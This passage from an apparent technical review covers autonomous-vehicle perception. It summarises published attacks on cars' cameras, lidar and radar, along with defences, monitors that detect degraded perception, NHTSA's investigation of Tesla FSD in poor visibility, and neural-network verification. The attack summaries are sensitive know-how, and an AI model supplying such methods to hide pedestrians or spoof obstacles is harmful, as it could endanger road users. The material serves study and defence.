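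Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason for the failures is that three of the four cars remember signs. The team showed each car a sign for as little as one second, removed it and waited for up to a minute. These three cars still responded as if the sign were there when they drove past its former position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while a false sign needs to be detected only once. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, then

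$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 10$, hiding a sign succeeds in 0.1 per cent of approaches and making a false one appear succeeds in 99.9 per cent. The formula exaggerates this difference if successive frames tend to fail together, as in fog. Sign memory protects against hiding attacks but makes appearing attacks easier. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from a reported level of about 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

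Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on production cars, because the car without it recognised every altered stop sign and the car that the attacks fooled had it. This kind of memory would not protect pedestrians either. Unlike signs, they move after the car detects them, and trackers typically discard an object after at most three seconds without a new detection.

Other driver-assistance functions may be easier to fool. Guo, Sato and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* that their attack can make a car under cruise control accelerate unsafely and hit the vehicle ahead. Their attack was dynamic, unlike most earlier physical attacks.

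### Training on attacked examples

The most direct defence against altered images is adversarial training, which includes the attacker's search in the training itself:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

For each training example, the program searches for the most harmful change within the limit, then adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. If the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as it would without the search. Accuracy on clean images often falls, because the network can no longer rely on faint patterns that the attacker could alter.

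The protection from adversarial training depends on the limit set on changes during training. A network trained against changes of two brightness levels per pixel has not been prepared for a sticker that changes a small area completely. Developers can train with stickers too, but that may not help against projected light. The search for harmful changes during training may also miss the most harmful one, leaving the network open to a better attack later. Methods for certified robustness avoid this by proving that no change within the limit can alter the output, but such proofs are difficult for large networks. Adversarial training also can't restore information that the sensor never recorded, so it is a weak defence against attacks that erase lidar points.

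### Light aimed at cameras and lidar

An attacker can project a pattern onto a sign for a few seconds and leave no trace. Shining light directly into a camera is a cruder attack. It overexposes part of the image, as low sun does, so the network is likely to miss any obstacle there. A car can at least detect when its cameras are completely blinded. Some Teslas, for example, display a warning when all three front cameras stop working properly.

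Lidar attacks can add false objects or remove real ones. Until recently, researchers had demonstrated them only at speeds up to 5 km/h and distances up to 15 m. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h on a closed road. The attack began when the car was about 110 m away, and a pedestrian stood 2 m to the side of the lane. With one recent lidar model, the detector normally found the pedestrian in at least 89 per cent of frames at distances of 20 to 60 m. Under attack at 60 km/h, it missed the pedestrian in at least 96 per cent.

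Sato and colleagues give 20 m as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. With the 0.5 s delay and 6 m/s² deceleration used earlier, a car needs about 31 m to stop. If the pedestrian were in the lane and the car detected them only at 20 m, it would hit them at about 42 km/h.

Newer lidars have two features that make attacks harder, although manufacturers added them mainly to prevent accidental interference between lidars. Timing randomisation makes it hard to predict when the lidar will send its next pulse. This defeats attacks that add a false object by sending light at the right moment, but not removal attacks that need no synchronisation. Pulse fingerprinting gives the outgoing pulses a pattern, so the lidar can reject light that does not match. In a stationary test on two lidars with fingerprinting, the existing removal attack erased at most about 20 per cent of the points.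 Sato and colleagues then developed an attack that uses partial knowledge of the lidar's scan timing, and it erased 96 per cent of the points on one lidar and all of them on the other.

The road test of this second attack is less convincing, because the detector often missed the pedestrian even without it:

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without attack | Missed under attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
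| 60–70 m | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |

The attack clearly worked beyond 50 m but made no measurable difference between 20 and 30 m. Sato and colleagues attribute this to the attacking device often failing to pick up the lidar's signal, and they expect better equipment to solve the problem. So far, there is evidence that the attack can defeat fingerprinting at a distance, but not that it can hide a pedestrian all the way to the braking point.

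The team also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that used an older lidar and ran Autoware.ai, an open-source driving program. Without interference, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car. Under a removal attack, it drove into the car in tests at up to 5 km/h. In another trial, it braked from 15 km/h to a stop for a wall that did not exist and stayed there while the attack continued. These tests show that false lidar data can control a vehicle's movements, but not that the same attack would work on a commercial robotaxi, which may have its own countermeasures.

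The vehicle found obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, without a neural network, so replacing the network with a simpler program does not protect against missing points. The guarantee by Bansal and colleagues does not cover missing points either, because it requires every solid surface within range to return an echo.

Removal attacks leave scattered, random-looking points in the data, and Sato and colleagues expect that software could recognise this pattern and slow the car. A follow-up paper, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), covers both the attacks and their detection.

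Attackers can disrupt lidar with electromagnetic interference instead of light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes tests in which such interference hid a car from the lidar of a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h. The interference acts on the sensor's electronics, so checking the pattern of incoming laser pulses may not be enough to stop the attack.

### Mirrors and conflicting sensors

A mirror can cause a lidar to make errors without emitting any signal. It redirects the beam, so the lidar may miss the object carrying the mirror or place a reflected object where there is nothing. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports both effects. Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting should not prevent this, because the returning light comes from the lidar itself.

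A camera might reveal the deception, since the false object would not appear in its image. But cameras and lidars also disagree without an attack, for example in the dark or when something blocks one sensor's view. If harmless causes produced a disagreement in one of every 1,000 encounters and attacks did so in one of every million, only about one disagreement in 1,000 would be due to an attack. Ignoring every disagreement would make the car miss real obstacles, while braking hard for each one would let an attacker stop it at will. Slowing down gently until the sensors agree is a reasonable compromise, but it still lets an attacker disrupt traffic.

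Checks between sensors can also fail if the fusion software relies too heavily on one sensor. According to *SoK* (2025), removing an object from lidar data leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates the fusion, the target is moving and close, and the attack continues with few interruptions. The first condition is realistic, since several fusion detectors described earlier found nothing without lidar. A detector that still works when one sensor fails makes the attacker's task harder but not impossible. Sato and colleagues consider fusion helpful but far from sufficient, because researchers have also found ways to attack cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors.

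### False radar echoes

Radar attacks can make a car detect a vehicle that isn't there, miss a real one or get its distance and speed wrong. Earlier studies such as *Who is in Control?* (2020) assumed that the attacker already knew the main properties of the radar's signal. Later attacks do not need this information in advance.

In *MadRadar*, Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) estimate the signal's properties while the radar is operating. In simulation, at least 90 per cent of their false objects appeared within 1.09 m of the intended distance and 0.12 m/s of the intended speed. Their prototype was less accurate, with 90 per cent of false objects within 9.67 m of the intended distance, and it worked at 1.5 GHz instead of the 76 to 81 GHz of current car radars. In one trial, a stationary radar stopped detecting a departing car as soon as the attack began, when the car was about 50 m away.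 In another, with both vehicles moving, the radar showed the attacker's car approaching when it was driving away.

These trials show that the principle works outside a simulation, but they did not involve a production radar. The attack also could not change the direction of an echo, so a false vehicle had to appear in line with the attacker. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) had earlier reported several moving false objects at chosen angles. It also reported using noise to remove objects in wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars at 76 to 78 GHz, although Hunt and colleagues describe their later work as the first to hide real objects from this type of radar.

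Randomising the radar's timing is a partial defence. When Hunt and colleagues slightly varied the start of each measurement, the attack could no longer place false objects accurately. They then tried an attack that covers a much wider range of distances and speeds, which still hid the real car. At the time, they knew of no commercial radar at these frequencies that randomised its signal in this way.

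*mmSpoof*, by Vennam, Jain and colleagues, describes an attack that defeats randomisation by altering the radar's own signal and sending it back. The false echo therefore pauses or changes whenever the radar's signal does. In outdoor tests, the attack produced false distances and speeds on a commercial vehicle-mounted radar at up to 100 m. That radar operated at 24 GHz, an older band, so the result doesn't establish how well the attack would work on current models.

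There is less evidence from complete cars. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2024) describes an attack on a Tesla Model S that created a ghost vehicle and disrupted the measurement of distance to the car ahead. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) reports tests of false-echo attacks on a self-driving Lincoln MKZ in scenarios that included emergency braking and lane changes. Neither result shows how often such an attack would succeed across different production cars.

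### Attacks and vandalism on public roads

None of these studies documents anyone other than researchers using an adversarial pattern or false sensor signals against a car on a public road. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to such an attack with their system, although it is expensive. They suggest that an attacker might want to damage the reputation of a driverless service.

Vandalism of road signs differs from a deliberate attack on a neural network because someone who sprays paint on a stop sign is usually not trying to fool one and has not searched for a pattern that would. For the detector, the paint is more like mud, which may or may not cover an important part of the sign. Tests by Vassilev and colleagues with graffiti and stickers show that such damage can matter, particularly in bad weather, but they are not evidence that anyone is attacking cars.

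The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. An attack that hides a pedestrian produces the same result as an ordinary false negative, and projected light or a false radar echo is gone by the time investigators arrive. Investigators could look for the random points that a lidar removal attack leaves behind, but only if the car stored its raw sensor data instead of just the list of detected objects.

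## Detecting when perception has degraded

Degradation detection identifies when perception has become unreliable and triggers a warning or a change in driving. Without it, a car may keep driving at 100 km/h in fog because its perception system detects no obstacles.

### An empty list has no confidence score

A detector attaches a confidence score to each box it reports, so a pedestrian it misses has no score. The planning software may receive the same empty list on an empty street in clear air as on a foggy street with a pedestrian in the lane.

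Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's path in one of every 100 encounters and the detector never gives a false alarm. If it misses a share $m$ of pedestrians, the probability that someone is there despite an empty list is

$$P = \frac{0.01\,m}{0.01\,m + 0.99}$$

Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that an obstacle is ahead. If the network's list of detected obstacles is empty, the chance that one is there anyway is about one in 10,000 in clear air, with a miss rate of 1 per cent, and about one in 110 in dense fog, with a miss rate of 90 per cent. The planning software needs the figure for the current conditions, but the list doesn't include it.

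Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) call this a silent failure in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*. YOLO11m's night-time results are an example, since it missed most of the people even though its confidence scores were accurate.

### Calibrated uncertainty

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match the share of its detections that are correct. Developers can improve calibration after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw score $z$ by a constant $T$ before converting it to a probability:

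$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

Temperature scaling divides a detector's raw score by a number $T$ before a sigmoid function converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1. A raw score of 2.2 becomes 0.90 if $T$ is 1 and 0.75 if $T$ is 2. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled images, so a value fitted on clear days may leave the confidence too high in fog. Changing $T$ only adjusts the confidence of boxes the detector has already produced, so it cannot add a box for a pedestrian the detector missed.

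Some detectors also estimate the uncertainty of each box's position. The network may output a range of likely positions for each edge, or the software may run the network several times with random units switched off and measure how far the boxes move. The planner can then leave more room around an object whose position is uncertain, but only if the network has detected the object.

Becker and colleagues tested whether such uncertainties, taken from the top three detections in each image, can be used to distinguish degraded images from clean ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen degraded image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The uncertainty measures scored between 49 and 55 per cent on the mildest corruptions, and the best measure reached 78 per cent on the strongest, where detectors miss many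 objects.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution monitor compares each new image with the training data instead of examining the boxes. One standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance $D$:

$$D^2 = (h-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-m)$$

Here $h$ is the list of features the network calculates for the new image, $m$ is their average over the training images, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features normally vary together. The distance is large when the features are unusual compared with the training data. Other monitors measure the distance to the most similar training images, or use a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how probable a set of features is.

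A scene can be unusual without being hard to see. A carnival float in bright sunshine may look very different from anything in the training data, while an ordinary street seen through a slightly dirty lens looks familiar. Becker and colleagues cite evidence that probability-based monitors rate clean images of new scenes as less probable than degraded images of familiar ones, so a low probability is not a reliable sign of degraded perception.

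An alarm about an unfamiliar object, such as a parade float, can be useful because the detector may never have learned to find such an object. But washing the lens won't help, so to choose a response, the car also needs to know whether the content or the quality of the image is unusual.

### Degradation manifolds

Becker and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB trained a monitor to respond to image quality and ignore content. It uses a small additional network to condense features from several layers of an existing detector into a vector $z$ of length 1, or a direction in a high-dimensional space. These directions are arranged by type and strength of damage, forming the "degradation manifold".

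To create the arrangement, the training program picks a random recipe of blur, noise, compression and similar effects, and applies it to two different clean images. It then adjusts the network so that these two images, $a$ and $b$, receive similar vectors and all others in the batch receive different ones. The standard loss for this purpose is

$$\ell(a,b) = -\log\frac{e^{z_a\cdot z_b/\tau_c}}{\sum_{k\neq a} e^{z_a\cdot z_k/\tau_c}}$$

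where the product $z_a\cdot z_b$ is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and $\tau_c$ sets how strongly the most similar wrong vectors count. The two images show different scenes but have the same damage, so the network can reduce the loss only by encoding the damage. The program also shrinks the degraded images and enlarges them again, which makes them slightly worse, and trains the network to separate these copies from the originals. Nobody has to label the type of damage or the cases in which the detector failed.

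The average vector of clean images, $\mu$, serves as the reference. The degradation score of a new image is

$$S = 1 - z\cdot\mu$$

and an image counts as degraded when $S$ exceeds a threshold. Developers set the threshold on clean images to obtain an acceptable rate of false alarms, and may have to reset it for a different camera.

The monitor runs alongside the detector and does not change it. The two can be trained together, but their training objectives conflict because a good detector gives the same output for a sharp image and a blurred one, while the monitor must tell them apart.

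The main test used COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, with corruptions that differed from the training recipes. These are AUROC values for some of the monitors:

| Monitor | Mildest corruption | Medium | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection confidence (RetinaNet) | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |
| Normalizing flow on early features | 49.7 | 55.1 | 73.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.9 | 70.3 | 74.6 |
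| Activation histograms | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| ARNIQA, an image-quality model | 73.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| Degradation manifold (YOLOv10) | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |

The advantage is largest for mild corruption, where an early warning would be most useful. With three other detectors, the manifold scored between 84 and 88 on the mildest corruptions and at least 96 on the strongest. Without retraining, it scored 94 on the mildest synthetic corruptions of the driving dataset KITTI and 99 on the strongest.

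Real weather was harder. On the Seeing Through Fog dataset, the monitor had to separate images taken in normal weather from these:

| Real weather | AUROC | AUROC after adding synthetic weather to the training |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Dense fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Heavy rain | 78.8 | 86.7 |

The same monitor reached 97.3 in dense fog on another dataset, DSERT-RoLL, so the result depends heavily on the recordings. Images from different kinds of weather may also differ in place or season, which could make them easier or harder to separate.

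An AUROC of 81.5 would be less useful in a car than it sounds. If the scores of clear and foggy images both follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that gives false alarms on 1 per cent of clear images would catch only about 14 per cent of foggy ones, compared with about 64 per cent at an AUROC of 97.1. At ten frames per second, even that false-alarm rate means one false alarm every ten seconds on average, so the software would have to wait for several alarms before reacting. The monitor judges each frame separately, and Becker and colleagues leave the use of video to future work.

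The score measures how far an image is from normal, not whether the detector has failed. A detector may find every pedestrian in a noisy image and miss one in a perfect image. For a car, it would be more useful to count the obstacles missed in frames without an alarm, which AUROC doesn't measure. The real-weather tests covered snow, fog and rain, but not glare or airborne dust.

### Finding dirt and measuring visibility

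A more specific monitor can indicate what is wrong. Soiling classifiers learn from labelled images of dirty lenses, such as those in *WoodScape*, and mark which parts of the picture are dirty. The car can then wash that camera or stop relying on the affected part of its view. A classifier trained on mud and water drops may not respond to a crack or a sticker. Test scores on *WoodScape* may also be too high because of the data leakage in that dataset.

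For fog, a car can estimate visibility in metres. According to the haze equation, the difference in brightness between a white lane marking and the asphalt beside it falls with distance in proportion to $e^{-\alpha d}$. If the difference is $c_1$ at distance $d_1$ and $c_2$ at the greater distance $d_2$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(c_1/c_2)}{d_2-d_1}$$

Suppose the marking is 60 brightness levels above the asphalt at 20 m and 33 levels above it at 40 m. Then $\alpha$ is 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of 100 m. The method assumes daylight, uniform fog and equally clean paint at both distances. A worn marking at 40 m would make the fog seem denser than it is, which is the safer error, while a worn marking at 20 m would make it seem thinner.

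### Disagreement between sensors

If radar tracks a car ahead from 120 m and the camera first confirms it at 45 m, the camera's current range for cars is about 45 m. This comparison measures detection directly instead of inferring it from image quality. The figure is optimistic for pedestrians, who are smaller than cars and have no lights, and the comparison can't be made on an empty road. Comparing the camera with lidar can also miss a failure in snow, because both sensors may fail to detect the same object and therefore still agree.

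A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, although fog can degrade all of them at once. It can also check its detections over time. A vehicle 30 m ahead cannot vanish between two frames, so a track that suddenly ends is evidence of a perception failure. This check misses vehicles that the detector has never found.

### Cleaning, slowing and stopping

Once a car has detected a problem, it should first try to remove the cause. Wipers and washers can clear water and mud, headlights help in the dark, and a shorter exposure helps with some glare. In fog or airborne dust, the car can only slow down, warn the driver, hand over control or stop.

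The stopping-distance formula from the first section gives the highest safe speed for a known visibility. Solving it for $v$ gives

$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2aD}$$

where $D$ is the distance at which the system or the driver can confirm an obstacle, $a$ is the deceleration and $t$ is the time before braking starts. With 50 m of visibility and a deceleration of 6 m/s², a system that reacts in 0.5 s can stop from about 78 km/h. A driver who needs 2.5 s after a warning can stop from only about 49 km/h. Wet roads lower both figures:

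| Deceleration | Braking starts after 0.5 s | Braking starts after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 78 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 65 km/h | 44 km/h |
| 2.5 m/s² | 53 km/h | 39 km/h |

When braking is left to the driver, a car that enters this fog at 78 km/h travels 54 m during the driver's 2.5 s reaction time, so it hits an obstacle 50 m ahead before braking begins. A warning when the obstacle comes into view is therefore too late. The system has to warn the driver when visibility falls, whether or not anything is on the road.

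These speeds apply only if the system confirms an obstacle at the full 50 m. It may confirm a person in a dark coat only at 30 m, which lowers the speed limit for a 0.5 s reaction on a dry road to about 58 km/h. The limit is lower still for an approaching vehicle, because both vehicles need room to stop.

Slowing down also takes time. If a car enters the fog at 100 km/h, needs one second to recognise it and then slows gently at 2 m/s², it travels about 100 m before it reaches 78 km/h. Until then, it is going too fast to stop for an obstacle that appears at the limit of visibility. It could brake harder, at the risk of being hit from behind, or recognise the fog bank before entering it.

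Handing over control makes most sense when the driver has a better view than the system, for example when mud covers a camera but the windscreen is clean. In dense fog, the driver may see little more than the camera shows and also has to work out what is happening. A driverless car can only slow down or stop. If it stops in its lane, it becomes an obstacle for drivers behind it in the fog, so it should leave the road if it can do so safely.

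### The investigation of Tesla's FSD

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system. It is Level 2, so the driver must supervise it at all times. NHTSA has told Tesla that one function could encourage drowsy drivers to use it.

In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles after reports of four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

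On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail. The case had grown to nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles. Investigators also planned to examine six more recent incidents. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which opened this stage, describes the suspected defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

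In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began removing radar in 2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was also concerned about the updated version.

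NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, notes that Tesla announced "direct photon-counting" in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If this means the network uses raw sensor readings instead of a processed image, it could preserve detail that processing would discard, but it could not recover detail from a saturated pixel or restore light scattered away by fog or dust.

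In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One was for a technical description of photon counting and the tests behind it. Another concerned "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had supplied earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision-only perception. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is not evidence in the dispute over camera-only driving.

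Several of NHTSA's other requests correspond to the quantities in the speed calculation. The agency asks how far away the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how much time passes between the first sign of an obstruction and its recognition, and from recognition to the alert and to disengagement. Investigators could use these figures to calculate whether an attentive driver had enough time to stop.

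The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at the road is more likely to notice a sound than a yellow message on a screen, though Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, such as frequent false alarms that led drivers to ignore the alert. The agency also wants to know what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether those changes caused more missed detections.

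NHTSA also questions Tesla's public statements. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe these claims have less reason to pay extra attention when visibility is poor.

Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those about photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". There appears to be no published reply on these points and no recall decision since.

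In November 2026, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to selected customers. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather and 25 times better results on critical interventions, though the 25-fold figure is not specific to poor visibility. Tesla also announces less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles, although a distracted driver may need more than 2.5 s to respond to a warning.

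The nine crashes do not show how often FSD fails in poor visibility. NHTSA selected them because they were crashes, so they exclude every drive on which the system gave a timely warning or the driver took over. There may also be more crashes, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying all relevant ones consistently. To calculate a rate, investigators would need the distance driven with FSD in glare, fog and dust, but NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, not by visibility. The crashes do show that warnings can be absent or late in ordinary conditions, which is enough to justify investigating a defect.

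### Robotaxis in bad weather

Robotaxi operators have no driver to warn, but they can decide not to send a car out. Regulators set some limits before the service starts. In September 2021 California's Department of Motor Vehicles let Waymo run a commercial service in rain and light fog, with a safety driver on board, on roads with limits of up to 65 mph (105 km/h). It let Cruise operate with no one at the wheel, but in nothing worse than light rain and light fog, at up to 30 mph (48 km/h), and only between 10 pm and 6 am. Cruise's lower speed left much more room for late detection. On a dry road, with the 0.5 s delay used above, a car needs about 22 m to stop from 30 mph and 85 m from 65 mph.

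Operators also pause service at short notice. Waymo suspended rides in the San Francisco Bay Area on 25 December 2025 because of a flash-flood warning. When Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, its terms allowed it to limit or suspend rides in bad weather. The Austin service's limited night hours also reduce driving in the dark. The two companies work in different climates and do not publish comparable visibility limits, so these examples don't show which is more cautious.

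A pause based on a weather warning doesn't depend on the car's own sensors, but an official warning covers a whole region, while a fog bank may cover a single bridge. If the first car to reach the fog reports the visibility, the operator can slow or divert the rest of the fleet, but that first car still has to detect the fog by itself.

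## What proofs and road mileage can establish

A developer can establish an upper limit on a detector's failure rate by proof or by counting failures on the road. A proof covers every case in a defined set, including untested cases, but someone has to define that set mathematically. Counting failures doesn't require a mathematical definition of fog or a pedestrian, but showing that a failure is rare takes an enormous number of miles.

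### Bounding a network's output

Neural-network verification calculates limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a set. The simplest method calculates lower and upper limits for each unit's output, layer by layer. For example, a network might take one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and add the outputs of two units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives limits of 0 and 2 for the sum.

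That limit is correct but loose, because the two units are never on together and the sum never exceeds 1. To prove that the output stays below 1.5, the program can split the range at zero. One unit is off in each half, so the limit is 1 in both, which proves the property. The best current tools combine this kind of splitting, called branch and bound, with tighter limits. Each split can double the number of cases, so the program may run out of time on a large network or a wide range of inputs.

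A yearly competition shows what these tools can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. These are four of the task sets:

| Task | Network | Inputs that may vary | Settled by the winner |
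|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | Five numbers describing the aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| Indoor object recognition | Up to 7.4 million parameters | Camera position, by about 0.01 mm, or angle, by about 0.00025° | 99 of 100 |
| Distance to a vehicle in a generated image | Up to 68 million parameters | Five numbers that determine the image | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying small photographs | Seven-layer networks | Every pixel value, by 1 to 8 levels out of 255 | 38 of 60 |

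The last set deliberately includes difficult cases. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks vary only a single pixel, so a network's size means little unless the range of inputs is also given. In the indoor task, the permitted camera movement is so small that a car at 100 km/h would cover it in less than half a microsecond.

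Proofs about small changes to every pixel are possible, but training a network to make them easier reduces its accuracy. One network in the last set, trained this way, classifies 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel value would alter the correct answer. For a similar network and changes of up to eight levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The fog in the earlier example changed the brightness of the pedestrian's coat by 163 levels.

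The task closest to obstacle detection uses a simplified version of the detector YOLOv2. The tool must show that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence after any permitted change. The images are 52 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole 1,920-pixel-wide image to that width would reduce the pedestrian 80 m away from 17 pixels tall to less than half a pixel.

Most of these image proofs also apply only to one particular image and images very close to it. Even ten thousand such proofs will almost certainly not cover the next image from a car's camera.

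The verification programs can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that the competition organisers recorded as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, although the computer running the network rounds its results. The organisers eventually want each tool to output a proof that can be checked separately.

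### Randomised smoothing and a light haze

Randomised smoothing doesn't analyse the network's units, so it works for networks of any size. Software adds random noise to an image many times, runs a classifier on each noisy copy and takes the most frequent answer. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the most frequent class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class a probability of at most $p_B$. No change to the original image smaller than the radius

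$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can then alter the answer. The size of a change is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33.

The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions largely overlap. In the worst case, a change of size $d$ lowers the leading class's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$ and raises the runner-up's to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. These two probabilities become equal when $d$ reaches $R$.

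With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A light haze that raises each value by 0.1 has a norm of $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 39. This is 67 times the radius, so the proof doesn't cover the haze. The network may still classify the hazy image correctly, but the developer needs other evidence that it does.

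Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. A radius of 39 with the same probabilities would require a $\sigma$ of about 17, and noise 17 times as large as the full brightness range would leave nothing recognisable in the image. The method is also slow, because the software can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling. To show with 95 per cent confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99, the network has to classify about 300 noisy copies of each frame, all with the same result. At ten frames per second, that means running the network 3,000 times a second.

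### Proofs with a learned noise model

Haze changes every pixel, but the changes depend on a few quantities, such as the density and brightness of the fog. A proof can cover a range of those quantities instead of every possible change to the pixels. The competition task with generated images takes this approach, using one number to set the distance to the vehicle and four to set the surroundings. Such a proof applies to real images only if the model that generates the images is accurate.

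Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, build the model in two parts:

$$y = g_n\big(x,\; g_c(x),\; \delta\big)$$

The simple sensor model $g_c$ calculates what a clean sensor would record when the vehicle is in state $x$ (its position, direction and so on). The noise model $g_n$, trained on recordings, turns that into the disturbed measurement $y$. The parameter $\delta$ sets the strength of the disturbance. The verifier then examines the whole loop of sensor, network, controller and vehicle movement.

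The model handles two kinds of noise separately. Benign noise, such as blur or a change in contrast, varies gradually as the vehicle moves, so a small neural network can learn to generate it. Adversarial noise, a term that doesn't imply an attacker here, changes abruptly, as when a shiny surface deflects a lidar beam at certain angles. A network with a continuous output would produce unrealistic measurements between "deflected" and "not deflected", so a classifier identifies which beams are affected, and the model sets their readings to the lidar's maximum range.

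The first case study is a standard computer exercise in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The controller receives the car's exact speed but has to estimate its position from an image of 20 × 30 pixels. The team proved that the car reaches the top from every starting position in a given range, at every tested level of contrast and blur. For blur alone, the program divided the problem into 2,057 parts that took an average of 17 hours each, or about four years of computing time in total. A server with 95 cores worked on the parts in parallel.

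The second study used real lidar data from a one-tenth-scale racing car. The team proved that the car, starting anywhere in a narrow strip in the middle of the corridor, gets round a right-hand bend without a collision. To keep the proof manageable, they used only 21 of the lidar's 1,081 beams. They also added a network that removes noise from the data before they reach the controller.

The guarantee applies to the learned noise model, and the evidence for that model is limited. It trained on all 115 recorded drives, which left none for a separate test. The average steering error it caused was small, but in some cases the error equalled the full steering range of 30°. The team also compared the share of safe drives in simulation and reality for four controllers, without the noise-removing network:

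| Controller | Safe drives, real car | Safe drives, with the noise model used in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% |
| 2, used in the proof | 90% | 92% |
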